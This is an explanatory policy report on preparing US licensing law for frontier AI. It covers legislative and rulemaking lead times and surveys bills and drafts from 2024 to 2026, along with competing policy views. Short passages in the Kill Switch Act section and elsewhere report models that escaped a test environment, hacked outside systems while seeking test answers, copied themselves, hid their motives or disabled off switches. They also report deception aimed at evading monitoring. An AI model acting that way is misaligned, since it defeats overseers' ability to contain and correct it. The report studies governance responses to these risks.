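# Standby legislation for licensing frontier AI

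## What standby legislation is and which delays it could remove

Standby legislation is law that a government prepares in advance and puts into force only when needed. In AI policy, the main candidate is a licensing law for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often identify these models by the computing power used to train them. A licensing law forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a frontier model, until a public authority approves it. As of December 2026, the United States, home of the leading developers, has no licensing statute for frontier models, although bills are before Congress.

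If the US government decided this week that frontier models need a licence, it would have to go through six steps under federal law to refuse one: drafting a bill, enacting it, securing money, writing detailed rules, putting staff and tests in place, and deciding on the application.

### From the decision to the first licence

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how restrictions on AI would fare in US courts, conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models, so Congress must grant it. The grant must be explicit, because under the major questions doctrine an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political weight has to show clear authorization from Congress. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its statute. Vague wording may save a week of drafting but lead a court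 to strike down the whole scheme. The bill therefore needs to specify whether it governs training, access over the internet, or publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy and run). It also needs to specify who makes licensing decisions, on what grounds, and who hears appeals.

A statutory definition of "frontier" AI can quickly become outdated. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments can prepare to regulate AI, gives the example of a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set the definition, since it can update it faster than a legislature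 can. This is sensible for a law that may go unused for years, but it leaves more to be settled in rulemaking after the statute passes.

Enacting a bill requires votes in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. Winter and Bullock count 27 bills that became law in all of 2023.

A US statute can authorize spending, but a separate appropriation has to supply the funds. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Even if that bill passed, CAISI would not receive the money until Congress appropriated it.

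Once the statute is in force, the authority writes detailed rules under it, called implementing regulations. Here they would fix what an application contains, which tests count and what result fails. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that the Administrative Procedure Act sets the procedure unless the authorizing statute provides a different one. By default, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. A White House office reviews significant rules twice, before the proposal and before the final version. Another law requires an agency to get clearance before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions. Mark and Scher expect licensing to need this clearance, which they say can take more than six months by itself.

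An agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it finds "good cause", for example because it is responding to a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It can then issue an interim final rule, which *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* (1995) describes as taking effect before the agency invites comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in August 2026 that agencies had cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed from 2013 to early 2025. But courts read the exception narrowly. Mark and Scher point to a district court that blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport because the agency had invoked good cause improperly. An agency may also find it harder to claim urgency if it had years to prepare its rules and did not. It would be safer for Congress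 to write exemptions from the comment procedure, the White House review and the paperwork clearance into the licensing statute itself, as Mark and Scher recommend.

Even with exemptions, the agency must justify its rules. Courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary or capricious", so the agency needs evidence for each criterion. Mark and Scher note that it has to do much of this research before the formal process begins.

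The authority also needs people who can judge an application. Winter and Bullock report that private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that US government hiring is slow. CAISI can build on its existing voluntary agreements, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says let it test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Developers can ignore a voluntary test they disagree with, but they will sue if they lose a licence over one, and the test must then hold up in court.

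A developer can apply only after these steps are complete. It submits evidence that its model is safe, evaluators check the evidence, and the authority decides. If the authority refuses, it must show a reasonable basis for finding that the model failed and must have treated other applicants consistently. Courts may also regard licensing as a restraint on speech, in which case Mark and Scher expect them to look for clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review.

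### Two lead times

This sequence has two parts, before and after the law takes effect. Statutory lead time runs from the political decision to act until the necessary law is in force, and covers drafting and enactment. Implementation lead time runs from then until the authority can make its first sound licensing decision, and covers regulations, recruitment, tests and the handling of the first application. Funding can delay either part, depending on when Congress appropriates it.

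The word "sound" matters because an authority with no criteria and no evaluators could still refuse every application on its first day. That would amount to a pause, meaning a temporary halt or deliberate slowing of frontier AI development. Some people want a pause, and a licensing statute is one way to enforce it, but a legislature that intends one should enact it openly. Blanket refusals under a law that provides for case-by-case judgment would be easy to challenge in court.

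The statute's text determines what developers may do while the authority gets ready. If the ban on unlicensed models starts on the day the statute takes effect, nobody can release a new frontier model until the authority is working, and the implementation lead time becomes an unintended pause. If the ban starts later, developers can release new models without a licence in the meantime. The delay remains either way, but developers bear it in the first case and the public bears it in the second.

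Some of the steps can overlap. An agency can recruit staff, build secure facilities and evaluate models while Congress is still debating, as CAISI does now. Officials can also draft regulations in the meantime, although they cannot formally propose them until a statute gives them the authority. Other steps must happen in order. Congress needs a bill's text before it can vote, and an agency needs criteria before it can refuse a license. The total delay is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and shortening a step outside that chain does not reduce it. Bullock argues that a government cannot realistically build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. If that is right, even if a bill passed in a week, an agency with no evaluators would still need a long time to build the expertise to carry it out.

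### Three ways to prepare

A pre-drafted bill is a finished legislative text that no legislature has enacted. For example, a Senate committee's lawyers might keep a frontier licensing bill on file and revise it every January. If criminals then used an AI model to help shut down a regional power grid, a senator could introduce the bill the same afternoon.

A dormant power already has the legislature's approval but has no effect until an official invokes it. For example, Congress could pass an act allowing the Commerce Secretary to require, by order, a licence for any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Developers would carry on as before until a Secretary made the order, perhaps in the fourth year after the act passed.

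A contingent trigger is an event or official finding, defined in a statute, that brings a duty or power into force. For example, the duty to hold a licence could begin thirty days after CAISI finds that at least one developer's model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. The duty would then take effect without a further decision by politicians. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this general kind, which they call "if-then commitments", as one way to keep regulation flexible.

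| Step | Pre-drafted bill | Dormant power | Contingent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Finished, if someone keeps it current | Finished | Finished, including the definition of the trigger |
| Enactment | Still to come, perhaps faster | Finished; an official must invoke the power | Finished; the event or finding must occur |
| Money | Still to come | Ready only if Congress funds an idle programme | Ready only if Congress funds an idle programme |
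| Implementing regulations | Drafts only | Can be final in advance, if the statute allows it | Can be final in advance, if the statute allows it |
| Staff and tests | No direct effect | Ready only with funding and practice | Ready only with funding and practice; the finding itself may need tests |
| First decision | No direct effect | Faster if staff have rehearsed it | Faster if staff have rehearsed it |

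A pre-drafted bill is by far the easiest of the three to prepare, but it leaves most of the work undone. The other two avoid the need to pass a law during an emergency, but they require winning a vote earlier, when fewer legislators may see the need.

A power that has been enacted may still not be usable. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveys older US statutes that might apply to AI and separates "shovel-ready" powers from those that an agency could use only after further steps, which may include new regulations. It also describes a standing power to train a reserve of outside executives for government service in a national defence emergency. The memorandum found no active reserve units. The statute was still in force, but the programme had been underfunded and mismanaged.

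Legislators who worry about open-ended powers can add a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless they renew it. But a standby power with such a clause can lapse before anyone has needed it.

### Emergency orders and licences

Much of the confusion about speed comes from treating emergency orders and licences as the same instrument. An emergency order is an official order to suspend or restrict a particular model immediately. Unlike a licence, it requires no prior application, but officials need the legal power to issue it and a person or organisation to address it to.

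In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Axios reported that month that the department imposed the restriction through a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary. Bullock objects that the company received no due process and that the department relied on powers designed for other purposes, but the letter still took effect.

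Licensing keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a model subject only to orders stays available until officials notice a danger and act on it. Licensing therefore needs a much larger administrative system, with criteria that applicants can read beforehand, an application procedure, evaluators and appeals. But it can prevent actions that an order would come too late to reverse. For example, if a developer has already published a model's weights, an order to stop distributing them will not retrieve the copies.

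A single statute can contain both instruments and start them at different times. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. A law could therefore be in force when the government can stop one model but cannot yet judge all of them, and the wait for that second power may be longer than the time it took to pass the bill.

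The distinction blurs once developers start to expect orders. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026). The think tank considers this a licensing regime in practice, though it had no licensing statute behind it and no public criteria. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The government set up pre-release approval within weeks because it left out the steps that take time, which are also the steps that let a developer or a court check the decision.

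### The question and three answers to it

If a government prepares licensing law while AI development continues, can it avoid most of the delay between deciding to act and having law in force? And how much would that help if the authority is not ready to use the law?

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while they acquire the staff, information and flexible legal powers to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Bullock adds that even the "statutory bones" of an oversight regime are worth enacting early, because the legal powers will then already exist when there is the political will to use them.

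Others think licensing cannot wait for a trigger. Mark and Scher do not rank licensing above other policies, but they warn that reacting after the event may be too late with AI that exceeds human intelligence. Hashim and colleagues consider even the SAFE AI Act's 18 months far too long at the present pace of progress.

A third group fears that standby powers would invite abuse or lock in the wrong rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that shifting political judgments would delay or reshape new models while development continued abroad. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI version of the US drug regulator to punish companies that are out of political favour. The Center for American Progress also fears abuse but would consider a temporary power to restrict models if Congress required disclosure and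 judicial review, and perhaps kept a right to override the president.

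## The bills and drafts that already exist

Congress could draw on at least nine texts for overseeing frontier models, which members of Congress, an advocacy group and an AI developer have written since April 2024. Most rely on audits, tests or emergency orders. Of those still under discussion on 6 December 2026, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a model is released.

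Some of these texts are bills. Others are discussion drafts circulated for comment, which Congress cannot vote on until a member introduces them. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. A sponsor who still wants the bill passed must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Texts from 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill for a legislator to adopt. A new federal agency would have licensed the most capable systems, and officials could have halted dangerous work in an emergency. *On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calling the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning one that blocks speech in advance. Mowshowitz thought the complaint predictable from Cato, but agreed that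 Congress needs people who can reliably tell it which bills would fail in court.

Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to check whether frontier models had adequate safeguards against use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks before they were released. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later.

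The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system, but they would not have to pass. The department would use the results to send Congress a plan for a permanent regime, and Congress would then have to pass a second statute to create a licence. Evidence-gathering would therefore start early, but the time needed to legislate for licensing would still lie ahead.

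### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. Four other members, two from each party, supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

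The draft relies mainly on outside audits. The Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the federal draft as a dramatic expansion of that idea. In return, developers would get three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

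On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the same four supporters as cosponsors. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the draft became a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft in that time.

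Some of the changes can be traced to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which pointed out that the June draft left out developers with revenue of $50 million or less and did not list a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a reportable incident. The July bill covers developers of any size, with lighter duties for small ones, and adds deception to the list of reportable incidents.

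### How the FRONTIER Act works

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model no later than its release and tell the government about serious safety incidents.

Larger developers have more duties. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it did. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its plan and safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally.

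A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and supervise the system. The July text requires licences for verifiers, not for models. An applicant submits its proposed benchmarks, its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier has verified prove inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

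A developer does not need a favourable verdict from the verifier before it releases a model. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time and recommends corrections. The developer must reply, and the verifier gives an opinion on the reply. The bill penalises a developer that denies access, skips an assessment or misleads the government. It lists no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary may specify in regulations when corrections are compulsory. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

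The closest thing to a developer's licence is a registration rule. Larger developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons but nothing about the safety of any model, and the bill gives officials no safety ground for rejecting it. A later Congress could turn the rule into a licence with a fairly short amendment adding a safety condition, because the ban on operating without a filing would already be law.

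The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, then replace it with a final order supported by written findings. An order could bar only one group of users or one kind of use. By default, an order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

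The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used an export-control letter to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 for that reason, though it could still have used export controls for other reasons. Congress would be defining in statute a power that had been improvised, and the choice of grounds for a restriction would then matter a great deal.

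The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold by regulation but may not lower it, which fits badly with a law meant to last. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as the DeepSeek example suggests they might, the agency could not bring those models under the act unless Congress amended it.

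Trahan published a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues report that it keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, but still has no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have overridden state laws on auditing, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

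### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models at short notice, so that they can obey an emergency order. *The Framework Podcast* (2026) names Lieu and Moran as the bill's sponsors and dates it to the same week in July as the FRONTIER Act. Days earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

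The bill would impose a technical duty without setting up a licensing or audit regime. Semafor doubts that this duty would be easy to carry out, since models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable off switches. An off switch also would not shut down copies of a model whose weights the company has already published.

### Anthropic's draft

According to Quartz (2026), a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block dangerous releases. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their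 models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill would have to report it to the department.

Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act except in how the government could stop a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold for an emergency order as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary signs the order and the developer contests it afterwards. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal court first, and the court would owe no deference to the department or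 the evaluators.

Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for the models. Hashim cites Bullock's prediction that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state frontier laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that blocking a model would probably become harder than it is now. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

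Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was not precise enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from being singled out by the executive branch a second time. That reading is plausible after the Fable 5 affair, and it is a reason to be cautious about any ready-made text from a regulated company.

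### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency authority over dangerous models that would leave states free to go further. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to a notice that Targeted News Service carried.

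The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Hashim and colleagues contrast this with the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, which rely on independent organisations for testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

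It is also the first of these bills to directly address the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how many resources it puts into building them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A government could use these powers to slow frontier development without refusing any applications, so this draft comes closer than the others to providing a legal basis for a pause.

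Schiff's MONITOR Act is a Senate bill, part of a package he announced on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its release. They think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The difference between the two matters when the regulator is slow. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and the Commerce Department has too few people to review it before June. An approval rule like MONITOR's makes the developer wait, while a power to block like SAFE's lets a developer that has met the standards and completed the tests go ahead unless the Secretary steps in.

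Another Senate bill may have better political prospects than either. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were still preparing a safety bill with the majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

| Text | Author | Status on 6 December 2026 | Who would act | What it creates |
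|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill | Advocacy group | Published April 2024 | New federal agency | Licence and emergency powers |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney and colleagues | Lapsed January 2025 | Office in Commerce | Review before release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025 | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing; plan for a permanent regime |
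| Great American AI Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Discussion draft; frontier part became the FRONTIER Act | Commerce, including CAISI | Audit duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan; revision by Trahan | Introduced July 2026; revised November | Commerce and licensed verifiers | Audit duty and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Introduced July 2026 | Developers | Duty to keep a means of shutdown |
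| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Not introduced; company revising it | Registered evaluators, Commerce, federal court | Audit duty; court-ordered blocks |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Discussion draft, 2 December | Commerce, including CAISI | Government tests, binding standards, power to block, emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Introduced 3 December | New regulator in Commerce, with independent verifiers | Licence before release |

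### Which texts are ready to enact

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is close to a finished statute. It defines its terms, creates its offices, and sets out powers, penalties and the relationship with state law. It still needs correcting, because several provisions refer to definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l) of section 2", although that section numbers its definitions. It also authorises no general funding, only a fee to cover the cost of registration, whereas the Great American AI Act would have authorised money for CAISI.

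The Commerce Secretary could use the bill's emergency power without waiting for regulations, because the bill itself defines the risk and the procedure. The audit system still needs regulations on what a company's risk plan must contain, how verifiers qualify and which changes to a model count as substantial. The bill requires ordinary rulemaking for all of these, without the exemptions that Mark and Scher recommend.

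A licensing authority could borrow the bill's standard, which defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But an examiner would need something more specific. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair hospital systems and the people who attack them, and two competent verifiers could weigh those uses differently and reach opposite verdicts. Under the July text, each verifier proposes its own measures and the Under Secretary approves them one plan at a time.

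The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act go further, but according to Hashim and colleagues, both would also leave the Commerce Department to establish the system of evaluations after the law had passed. Congressional leaders could bring MONITOR to a vote at any time. If it passed, the law would require approval, but the regulator would still have to work out which results earn it. SAFE still needs a member of Congress to introduce it, and the government would also set its standards later.

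Anthropic's draft largely avoids this delay, because the Commerce Department would not have to write any standards. But Congress would have to pass another law whenever it wanted stricter standards.

The Center for AI Policy published the oldest licensing text, a model bill, two months before the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. A committee using the bill today would have to recheck every broad grant of power in it.

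## The view that powers should be written now and used later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to spend heavily on preparing to regulate frontier AI while regulating it only lightly for now, an approach they call "radical optionality". In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast episode about an essay on the idea, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) contrast this approach with leaving AI to the market and with locking in detailed rules too early. The attraction for licensing is that a legislature could create a power now and decide later whether to use it.

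### The four premises

Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that "transformative AI" will arrive within ten years. They mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They do not defend this premise, and their argument requires only that it be a real possibility.

Their second premise is deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, and how best to govern them. Legislators who write detailed rules under those conditions can easily regulate the wrong thing. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. Mistaken rules also tend to last. Winter and Bullock think regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because cheap reactors would have replaced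 power stations that pollute the air.

A handful of cases cannot show how often early rules fail. Standby law can go wrong in the same way, since an outdated definition is as hard to amend in a dormant statute as in an active one. But the definition does less damage until someone invokes the statute.

Winter and Bullock also assume that governments will end up regulating transformative AI, because it will have major military uses and hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. If so, the practical choice is between a prepared government and an unprepared one, and the unprepared one is more likely to overreact or to burden companies without protecting the public. Bullock sees the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 as this kind of unprepared scramble. In a July article, Bullock (2026) suggests that AI companies might themselves prefer a competent regulator if public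 demand for regulation suddenly surges.

The last premise is that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible, lawful powers. Governments are also slow to recognise exponential trends. The International Energy Agency, for example, underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Winter and Bullock expect that if officials start building only when the danger is unmistakable, the best time for a proportionate response will have passed. They conclude that governments should build capacity now and restrict AI later, if that proves necessary.

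Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical because it would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5 percent justifies the cost, because the invention at stake may be the most important in history. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all their recommendations, although Clark works at Anthropic, which would be subject to them. Taken alone, the argument from a 5 percent chance of success would justify almost any spending on AI policy, and it is persuasive only for measures that do little harm when they fail.

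### The measures, and the missing licence

Winter and Bullock therefore choose measures that cost taxpayers money but hardly slow developers down. Several of these measures would give the government better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to a government office, and auditors would check both. The burden can be small. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Employees who report a serious danger would be protected from retaliation even if their company had broken no law. Agencies and allied governments would set up secure channels for sharing what they learn.

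Other measures would build government capacity. Congress would write CAISI into statute and increase its funding, which is roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart receives. Officials could call on a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts in an emergency. The government would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Winter and Bullock also want rules that agencies can update, and they oppose any broad ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist.

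Winter and Bullock's list does not include a standby licensing power. They reject Food and Drug Administration-style licensing, under which developers could build only systems already proven safe, as a policy for today. They also deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which gives the president authority over private industry for national defence. A government might use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents.

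Standby licensing is a natural extension of Winter and Bullock's argument. When they announced the essay, they included "legal authorities" among the things governments should build rapidly. Their conditional rules could also bring a licensing duty into force.

But the extension weakens their defence against one objection. Critics may say that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". A power to forbid the release of a model is that kind of authority, so anyone who adds it needs a different reply, such as pointing to strict limits in the statute and review by a court. Clark doubts Winter and Bullock's reply even for their own milder measures, because a determined government can make a power far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

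Winter and Bullock acknowledge that flexible powers also weaken democratic control. An agency that can skip public comment acts faster, but the public loses a chance to object. They think an unprepared government is the greater danger to democracy, because it might respond to a crisis by taking over AI development in a secretive national project.

### Statutes for officials who change their minds

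In the essay on the Great American AI Act, Bullock also argues that a sound statute can be worth having even if the department in charge administers it badly at first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, so the Commerce Department might have neglected its new duties. But political will can change much faster than law. The White House had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI when, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By mid-June the White House had ordered a voluntary programme for testing models before release, and senior officials had considered compulsory licensing like the FDA's.

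If another shock changed minds at the Commerce Department, officials could use whatever powers the statute already gave them. Without a statute, they would have to ask Congress for new powers or stretch old ones.

How much a later official could do depends on how Congress wrote the law. Bullock contrasts the federal draft with the Illinois audit law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. A new governor who wanted stricter audits would have to go back to the legislature, whereas a federal agency with rulemaking power could tighten its requirements as soon as its leaders wanted to. Licensing needs explicit authority, however, so a future Commerce Secretary could make audits tougher under an audit statute but probably could not turn them into a licensing requirement. To allow that, Congress would have to include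 a dormant licensing power from the start.

The argument for writing powers now and using them later works better for the law itself than for the capacity to implement it. A statute remains in force through years of neglect, but a neglected agency would still need almost all the usual time to prepare to implement it when the political mood changed.

### What a government needs before it can order a halt

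The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to be ready to halt frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades, which is a much stronger measure than licensing. Its researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably escape control and cause human extinction if companies built it soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) accept that governments are not yet willing to order a halt, and their main request is to "preserve the option to halt".

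They call this option an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to shut down dangerous AI projects around the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

The legal side of the Off Switch is still mostly a list of questions. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what powers. They also ask what the chain of command would be, which components need long preparation, and whether a purely domestic version could serve as a first step.

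The technical side is further along. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and rates how ready the technology for each was in July 2025. Fifteen, including tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres, faced no technological hurdles, so the remaining obstacles are mainly law, money, staff and international agreement. Twelve needed significant work. The other eight, such as chips that securely report their own location, had no working prototypes, and passing a statute in an emergency would not produce them.

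Emergency shutdown is a separate problem. Turning off a data centre is technically fairly simple, but Barnett and colleagues are not sure that anyone could shut down a model that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. They also expect chips to become harder to track the longer governments wait. They conclude that without serious work now, a halt will be difficult even if governments want one.

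MIRI has also written out the stronger measure in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, which amounts to licensing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective, a weakness it shares with pre-drafted bills.

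MIRI and Winter and Bullock agree on a good deal of the groundwork:

| Measure | Readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues | Do Winter and Bullock recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting by developers | High | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of models | High | Yes |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High | Yes |
| Security for model weights | Medium | Yes, through voluntary standards |
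| Tracking of chip shipments | High | No |
| Inspection of data centres | High | No |
| Limits on publishing model weights | High | No |
| Bans on some AI research | Medium | No |

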